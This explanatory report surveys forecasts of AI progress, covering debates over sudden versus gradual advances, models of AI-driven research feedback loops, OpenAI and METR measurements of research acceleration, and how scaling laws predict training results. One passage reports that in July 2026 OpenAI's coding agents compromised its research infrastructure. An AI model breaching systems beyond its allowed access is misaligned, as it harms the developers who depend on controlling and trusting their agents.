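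By February 2026, Byrnes had softened that estimate slightly. In the interview, he drops the word "plateau", since language models keep improving in some ways, and says he would probably have been surprised by what they can do now. He still doesn't expect them to build new concepts on top of other new concepts for years, as humanity did with no outside help. He accepts that a language model might invent a new mathematical concept, but not that it could then spend months building on it with all the new knowledge held in its working text instead of its weights. Proving an old conjecture, however hard, therefore wouldn't refute his view, though founding a new field and continuing to extend it would come much closer.

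To leap ahead, one model would need continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one reader cites a method that the company Sakana published in February 2026 for instantly updating a language model from a document. If developers are adding this ability in stages, it is less likely to arrive all at once.

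### Whether new methods break the trend

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring only subtle improvements and that AI agents would remain unreliable outside familiar tasks. But Ruthenis also expected someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, after which everyone would by default die within a year. That approach might be completely new or only a slight change to the existing architecture.

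The predictions about language models have held up poorly. In late 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Ruthenis had allowed for this, writing that if mathematics were "solved", it might invalidate the other predictions. The new approach could still arrive, but it would now have to overtake much stronger language models.

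Readers of the essay disputed that large gains would come suddenly at the end. They argued that new methods in machine learning usually descend from older ones and improve through many small contributions. Even the transformer, the obvious candidate for an exception, built on earlier work. Attention, its central mechanism, had appeared in machine translation three years earlier, and other parts were older still. Loss fell faster after transformers replaced the previous kind of network, but the rate less than doubled. For one year to bring as much progress as the eight fairly quiet years before it, the rate would have to rise about eightfold.

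Even a method that doesn't build on earlier ones needn't bring a leap in performance. Cars weren't developed from horses, but the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses at getting people around. New methods tend to start out bad, and people switch to them once they become slightly better than the old ones. This is a good reason to expect continuity, but it assumes that somebody uses the intermediate versions. Byrnes expects almost no period in which that happens.

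The evidence for many small contributions is mixed. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, participants cut the time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate innovations. But an earlier estimate credited better algorithms with making pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested key innovations from this period by removing them. At small scale, they could account for a factor of less than ten, which is less than a quarter of the way to 22,000 even on a logarithmic scale.

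Most of the remaining gain comes from innovations that help more as computing power grows, according to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same research group, MIT FutureTech. For instance, if a method's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power, it grows 64-fold over a millionfold increase. Such a method may look unremarkable when invented but become very important years later.

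So a few innovations can matter far more than the rest without causing a leap, as long as the computing power needed to realise their advantage grows slowly. But enormous data centres now exist, so the developers of a new method of this kind could achieve in months a gain that once took years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the influence of such methods as weak evidence against inferring future progress from the past. Byrnes goes further, arguing that the long series of efficiency gains in language models comes from their reliance on data and computing power, and wouldn't carry over to a brain-like AI.

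### How often major new methods arrive

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander addresses people who think AI is no cause for worry because it still needs a new paradigm. He lists the main advances that led to current models.

| Date | Landmark |
| --- | --- |
| 1950s | Neural networks |
| 1967 | Networks with several layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning |
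| 2017 | The transformer and large language models |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained with human feedback |
| 2024 | Chain of thought and more computing power when answering |

He estimates the next wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. If T years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

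T / (T + t)

Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. Alexander thinks the real waits will be shorter, because the field has many more researchers and AI will increasingly help them.

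The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next advance comparable to the transformer. It uses only the time since the last advance and doesn't account for what researchers are currently trying, so it is better as an argument against confidence than as a forecast. Still, the formula makes it hard to dismiss a new method as a remote prospect, even for someone who thinks language models are a dead end.

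Alexander doesn't expect the new method to bring a leap, though. New paradigms have mostly let progress continue after an old method stopped turning more computing power into better results. Developers have little reason to risk switching to one while language models are still improving. If the models stop improving, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while developers try the proposals they already have, and then progress at about the old rate. Reasoning models, a recent example of a new method, roughly doubled the slope of one capability index. That progress was faster than Alexander's rule suggests, but far short of the leap Byrnes describes.

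Alexander also notes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which a successor wouldn't need to repeat. This is in some tension with his forecast that the rate won't change. If the computing power already exists, the next important method could have its effect much faster than the transformer did, even if the idea is no better.

### Where the two views part

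The gradual view and the leap view disagree about several matters of fact:

- Whether AI can make up for a missing faculty with the ones it has. If it can, its usefulness will rise before the last piece arrives.
- Whether a half-finished version of a new method is worth using. Greenblatt expects that it will be, perhaps in combination with language models, while Byrnes expects it to look unimpressive until it is nearly complete.
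- How much computing power a new method needs when it first works. If it needs a large data centre, only a few developers can build it. If it needs one gaming card, tens of thousands of people could.
- How long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Byrnes allows two years at most, and Christiano said in 2021 that AI might take about a year merely to double its impact once it had matched human output.
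- How quickly rivals can copy a breakthrough, compared with how quickly the first developer can exploit it.

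## The view that progress will stay smooth but become very fast

On the smooth-but-fast view, the existing kind of AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within two years, without any single large step. AI would do more and more of the work of improving AI, so improvements would come faster and faster, and a developer might eventually make ten years' worth of them in one year. Byrnes also expects AI to go that far within two years, but only after someone invents a new kind of AI.

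Better AI leads to more and better research, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Forecasters have been modelling these opposing effects for years, and in 2026 they got some measurements from inside the AI companies.

### A model of the feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen once AI could do every task in AI research. It assumes that the supply of chips then stops growing, so all further progress has to come from better software. In its toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The improvements in two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

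Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The doublings then take two months, three months and four and a half months, because each needs three times as many papers as the last while the workforce only doubles, so progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first takes two months, the second one and a half, and the third a little over one. If that pattern continued, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months.

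Forethought captures this in a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Another doubling of software then requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Twice as many AI researchers share the work, so it takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. The table applies this to a first doubling that takes one month.

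| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings completed in six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.71 | No limit |

With r at 1.2, the doublings would also become infinitely fast, but only after about nine months. Infinite speed is impossible, because r has to fall toward zero as software approaches the limits of what a fixed set of chips can do. Nobody knows how far beyond human ability those limits are.

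Even a fizzle could be fast for a while. With r at 0.7, the doublings after the first take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Forethought thinks this is very roughly how much the best AI systems were already improving each year, counting the gains from better chips and bigger budgets. But in this case, the systems improving at that rate could already do all of AI research.

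### How large r might be

Forethought estimates r from historical data on research done by people. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI gave a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

These figures cover only efficiency. Forethought raises them to account for better post-training and for abilities that older software lacked altogether. It estimates, more by guesswork than by measurement, that each might raise the figures by a factor of up to two, and its best guess is 1 to 4.

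A serious objection is that all this progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. Researchers test their ideas by training models, so the growing supply of chips may explain much of it. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply stays fixed. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top, runaway acceleration happens within months, so the estimate doesn't settle whether progress would slow down or speed up.

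The MIT research on scale-dependent methods strengthens the objection. If most efficiency gains came from methods that help more as computing power grows, the gains should slow down when computing power stops growing.

However, more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Forethought adds that AI researchers could catch bugs before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

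Training time raises a similar problem, since a new model can take months to train. But a developer that made training 30 times more efficient could use a factor of three to shorten the run and the remaining factor of ten to make the model larger. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a runaway loop rather than prevent it. Companies would also keep buying chips, so a loop that would slow down on fixed hardware might still speed up.

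### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how quickly the company's researchers took up coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday a person did. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company started counting in January 2025, although its computing power had also grown a lot.

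OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks the agents had completed and how long each would have taken a person, and left out the uncertain cases. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents succeed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates by task length.

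| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March | Completed unaided, October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. So the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents. The median had reached $2,400, about four times the August figure.

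None of this directly measures how fast the models are improving. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly and none of the rest, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It also expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

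METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure overall progress. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training compute, staffing, the use of AI, and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was nearer 1.3 or 3.

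Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

An acceleration could look like a single jump to someone who sees only a company's public models, and like a trend break to someone inside the company who also sees the unreleased ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule out this reading.

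METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

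Reasoning models might explain the speed-up instead. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of ability, apparently because reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before reasoning models arrived, so its early months may make the later rate look faster by comparison. But most of the baseline falls after they arrived, and their arrival in late 2024 doesn't explain why progress would speed up again a year later.

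It is harder to tell whether the whole industry is speeding up. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total can therefore accelerate because Anthropic makes up more of it, even if neither company is growing faster than before.

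METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Early in November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" a second threshold, for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. The company's policy defines this as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judges from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed this second threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

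### How much faster the researchers must be working

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in the work of researchers. Cotra estimates how much larger.

Overall progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

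Finding better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much labour, as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten working days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

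Thomas Kwa, also at METR, started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff were producing about eight times as much code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and coding and other work can partly substitute for each other in the way economists often assume, the researcher gets about 2.8 (√8) times as much done. This estimate includes only the help with coding, so it could be consistent with Cotra's figure. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

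A reader pointed out that if coding can't replace any of the other work, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their output of code, even if coding became instant. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that code is replacing other work or that much of the extra code has little value.

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But on the simple assumptions above, doubling the original pace takes nine times the labour, and quadrupling it takes 49 times, even before easy ideas run short. The amount of labour alone is therefore a poor guide to how much faster progress will become. AI might still supply enough labour for these speed-ups, since developers can run more copies as models get cheaper.

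### Naam's two critiques

In a September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer and futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps improve AI, but argues that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate puts the loop at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is just enough, which is well below Forethought's range for r if the two scales are comparable. Naam writes that ideas get harder to find and that a steady pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. Developers may therefore need better AI just to keep progress from slowing down.

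Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration at that point. METR's estimate, published six weeks later, shows a speed-up at one company, but this doesn't refute the rest of his argument. Ten times as much labour could double the pace for a year or two, and the pace would then fall back as the easier ideas ran out. Cotra accepts this mechanism and thinks AI's help has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. She and Naam disagree about whether that help will grow quickly enough.

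The second critique is about the length of tasks that AI can do. Many forecasts rely on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures tasks by how long they take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published in November, compares the horizons that such forecasts imply with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own work.

At a success rate of 80%, the horizon implied by a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 33 times the one OpenAI found in-house and 41 times Google's. The AI 2027 scenario was too high by factors of 111 and 114. For the best models as of 1 September, the index implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict.

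Naam attributes the gap to benchmark makers choosing tasks that a computer can score, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. This is a convincing partial explanation, and METR acknowledges the problem. But the size of the gap also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so they can look weak or impressive depending on the success rate required.

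In his essay, Naam also answers objections from readers, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index might be the wrong measure and that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. He criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data, without which outsiders can't check the second possibility.

A third objection was that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which could matter a lot at an 80% success rate. If a quarter of the tasks researchers gave to agents were impossible as stated, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. If only 5% were impossible, an agent would still have to complete 84% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The objection would explain more of the gap if impossible tasks were common even among short ones.

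It is also unclear how reliable agents must be to sustain the feedback loop. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time and its failures are independent, three attempts give an 84% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are useful when a researcher can easily tell which one worked, as with code that must pass a test. They help much less when checking the answer takes as long as doing the task, or when the agent fails for the same reason every time.

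### How soon AI might do all the research

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a probability of more than 60% that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts full automation of AI research by the same date at just under 30%, up from about 15%, though its author calls these guesses unstable. The increase came mainly with much higher expectations of AI's performance on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

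Software tasks with results that are easy to check are a favourable case for AI. An AI researcher often has to run a large experiment to find out whether an idea works, and the result may not hold at a larger scale. Progress on the software tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how soon AI can do the rest of the research.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said in September that it already had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Mowshowitz quotes an even faster forecast, which Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data. In that forecast, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

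None of these dates is a forecast of a runaway loop. Progress could still fizzle out after full automation if r is below 1, and Naam doubts that even fully autonomous research would cause an explosion soon.

### Whether automation makes development more routine

Automated research probably makes daily development work more routine but makes its results over a year or more harder to predict. At OpenAI, agents are best at monitoring training runs, and staff report that they are also very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and OpenAI says one team stopped holding them. A developer that can find and fix faults this easily should be able to repeat a known process more reliably.

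Where the process will lead is harder to forecast. When human researchers set the pace, a forecaster can extrapolate from slow-moving quantities such as hiring and spending, but in a feedback loop, small errors in the forecast grow. The table above shows three doublings in six months (an eightfold improvement) with r at 0.7, and nine (a 512-fold improvement) with r at 1.2. Forethought's range for r is wider than the gap between those two values.

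Forecasters have already had trouble predicting the pace. Mowshowitz says that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell faster during 2026 than before. Clark thinks fully automated research would lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

A developer might still be able to predict what its next training run will produce. If the relation between computing power and loss held steady, faster research would produce each result sooner without making it harder to predict. But the research also changes the training methods, so the developer has to measure the relation again. It may rely on AI-written reports to do this, so automating its research could leave it knowing less about its own models.

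Agents can also interrupt the research they are supposed to speed up. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down its training service, and computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to new restrictions. In August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted that model further. Computing power for Astra's reinforcement learning fell by another 59% in the following week, but OpenAI found that increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline.

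## How the result of a training run is forecast

A frontier training run is too expensive to repeat, so developers try to predict its result before they start. They train many small models, fit a formula to the results, and use it to estimate how a much larger run will turn out. In pretraining, such forecasts have stayed accurate when computing power increased a thousandfold or more. In reinforcement learning, published forecasts extend only about two or three times beyond the data used to fit them.

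### From small models to a formula

The best-known formula comes from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). To learn how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and the amount of training text, the researchers trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (another name for weights), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

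One of their methods was to fix a compute budget and vary the model size. At each of nine budgets, they plotted the final loss against the number of parameters and got a U-shaped curve. Models to the left of the lowest point were too small, and models to the right were too large to train on enough text within the budget. A line through the lowest points of the nine curves then predicted the best model size for untried budgets.

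Another method was to fit a single formula to the final losses of all the models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a text will continue. The second is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A fitting program chose the five constants that brought the formula closest to the measured losses, while limiting the influence of outliers.

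For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 6 × 10^23 in total. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens therefore takes a hundred times as much computation. This lowers the penalties to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss to about 1.81. Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely next tokens, falls from about 6.9 to about 6.1.

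The returns diminish quickly. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12, and a second would lower it by only another 0.06.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their forecast by training a large model. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Results from small models suggested that the same computing power would produce a better model with a quarter as many parameters and over four times as much training text. DeepMind trained such a model, Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

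### A good fit can still mislead

Chinchilla was a success for forecasting, but it also exposed an expensive mistake in an earlier forecast. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had published a scaling law under which the best use of ten times the computing power was to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had 20.

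Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. The rate should fall during a run, at a pace that suits the run's length. The earlier study used the same schedule for every model, which made shorter runs look less effective than they could be. Its models were also much smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Both studies found smooth curves, but the earlier one led developers to build models that were too large for their training data.

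The Chinchilla formula had an error of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The original fit also came with margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. It turned out that the fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors where it should have added them up. DeepMind had also rounded the constants for publication, which made the fit worse. The corrected formula is

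L = 1.82 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table compares the two.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, original formula | Loss, corrected formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 0.3 trillion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The two formulas predict nearly the same loss for Gopher, and both predict a lower loss for Chinchilla. Their predictions differ more for models further from the data used to fit the formulas. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for the third model, slightly below the corrected formula's minimum of 1.82. If the correction is right, no model of this kind could reach 1.81 with any amount of computing power, though the minimum is uncertain by about 0.03.

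The original formula also implied that a model should have about 70 training tokens per parameter. DeepMind avoided the consequences of this error because it had also estimated the ratio with two other methods, and it used 20, in line with their results. The corrected formula also gives about 20. Its two exponents are nearly equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this keeps the best ratio almost constant as budgets grow.

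### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast over a much longer distance. OpenAI fitted a simpler formula, with computing power C as the only input:

L(C) = aC^b + c

OpenAI fitted a curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and used it to predict GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's internal code, which had been kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and the prediction was highly accurate.

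OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write code. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell according to a power law as computing power increased. Suppose a model solves every problem a quarter of the time, and a thousandfold increase in computing power halves this average. Halving the logarithm means taking the square root of the pass rate, which rises from 25% to 50%. Another thousandfold increase would raise the pass rate to 71%.

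OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions for GPT-4, based on models that used at most a thousandth of the computing power, were very accurate on the third-easiest group and almost as accurate on the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The method requires the small models to solve each problem at least occasionally. If a small model fails a thousand times in a row, its true pass rate could be one in two thousand or one in a billion, and those two rates lead to very different forecasts for a larger model. So the method is of little use for predicting abilities that small models don't show at all.

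In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and its outcome, then judges whether taking the bet was the right decision. The correct answer depends on the odds, but the outcome can mislead the model. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

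*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Meta first used small models to predict how much probability the full-sized model would give to the correct answers. It then used an S-shaped curve to convert this into a percentage of correct answers. The forecast covered nearly four orders of magnitude of computing power and was only slightly too low.

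Two things made this test easier. For the second step, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which had taken much more computing power to train than the small ones, so it didn't have to extrapolate the S-curve as far. And GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on ARC Challenge, so people knew a language model could do well on it.

Meta used the same small models to choose the size of Llama 3. Extrapolating from them gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio. Meta settled on 405 billion parameters, since the curve of loss against model size is flatter near its minimum at larger compute budgets, and a small error in size has little effect. Scaling laws therefore seem to share a general shape, but each developer has to measure the constants for its own data and methods.

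### What small experiments can settle

Developers have had years to refine the method since then, but small models can still give misleading results. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the main reason is poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to the settings a developer chooses before each run, such as the learning rate. A scaling law appears only if every model in the comparison has nearly the best settings.

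The researchers, from Meta and New York University, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably, with 64 they got a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

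Thorough tuning is practical at this scale because the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model's size, so the compute needed rises with the square of that size. They estimate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

But good tuning doesn't make long extrapolations reliable. When Lourie and colleagues repeated a fit with different samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, mainly because they levelled off at different minimum values. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a similar problem with the Chinchilla formula, which predicts large runs less accurately the more their computing power exceeds that of the runs used to fit it.

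Assumptions about the floor can change a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on the modern arrangement. In small experiments, it was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes they tried. It was also forecast to stay ahead at larger sizes if both arrangements had the same floor, but the old arrangement would eventually overtake it if each had its own. The researchers couldn't tell from the data which assumption was right, so they relied on the sizes they had measured and on how easy each design was to tune.

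Changes in training data also limit forecasts based on loss. Among models trained on the same data, those with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, so a developer who lowers the loss can expect a better model. This does not hold when the data changes, and developers change it routinely. Meta did so even during the Llama 3 run, adding more mathematics, more recent web pages and more non-English text. Small experiments are therefore a better guide to network design than to the choice of training text, although much of the recent improvement in models has come from better text. Meta credits Llama 3's gains mainly to data and scale.

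Forecasts of performance on single tasks are less reliable than forecasts of loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance on some tasks improves steadily with scale, while on others it levels off or gets worse. It also found that standard formulas for predicting task scores had about four times as much error on unfamiliar kinds of models.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to forecast

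Pretraining loss falls along a curve with no sudden end, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%, and in practice it often levels off well below that. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fit an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the computing power used so far, M is the value of C at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

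The early part of a run contains little information about the ceiling. For example, two training recipes might both start at 30%, with B equal to 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). The other has a ceiling of 90% and reaches the halfway point after 20,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, ceiling of 60% | Pass rate, ceiling of 90% |
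| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 32.7% | 32.9% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 57.3% | 80.0% |

After 1,000 GPU-hours the recipes are almost equally good, but after 100,000 one is far better. When Khatri and colleagues ran the same recipe three times, the estimated ceiling still varied by about two percentage points either way.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" reports more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments to find a reinforcement learning (RL) recipe that behaves predictably. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with the best recipe correctly forecast its course up to 100,000. For a larger model, the forecast ran from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. This is progress in an area the paper calls "more art than science", but the 100,000-hour forecast required completing half the run first, whereas OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from models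 trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Small technical choices can also change the ceiling. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Some recipes that looked better early on did worse in long runs, and others became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

Khatri and colleagues mainly forecast performance on questions from the same collection as the training questions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also tested other subjects. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and used them to forecast results up to step 350, at nearly double the computing power. The forecasts were reliable in mathematics and for the average score, but much less so in coding and planning. One run kept improving along a straight line (with computing power on a logarithmic scale), while the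 other, whose training data included some coding problems, began to level off. Over the first 200 steps, a straight line and an S-curve had often fitted the results about equally well.

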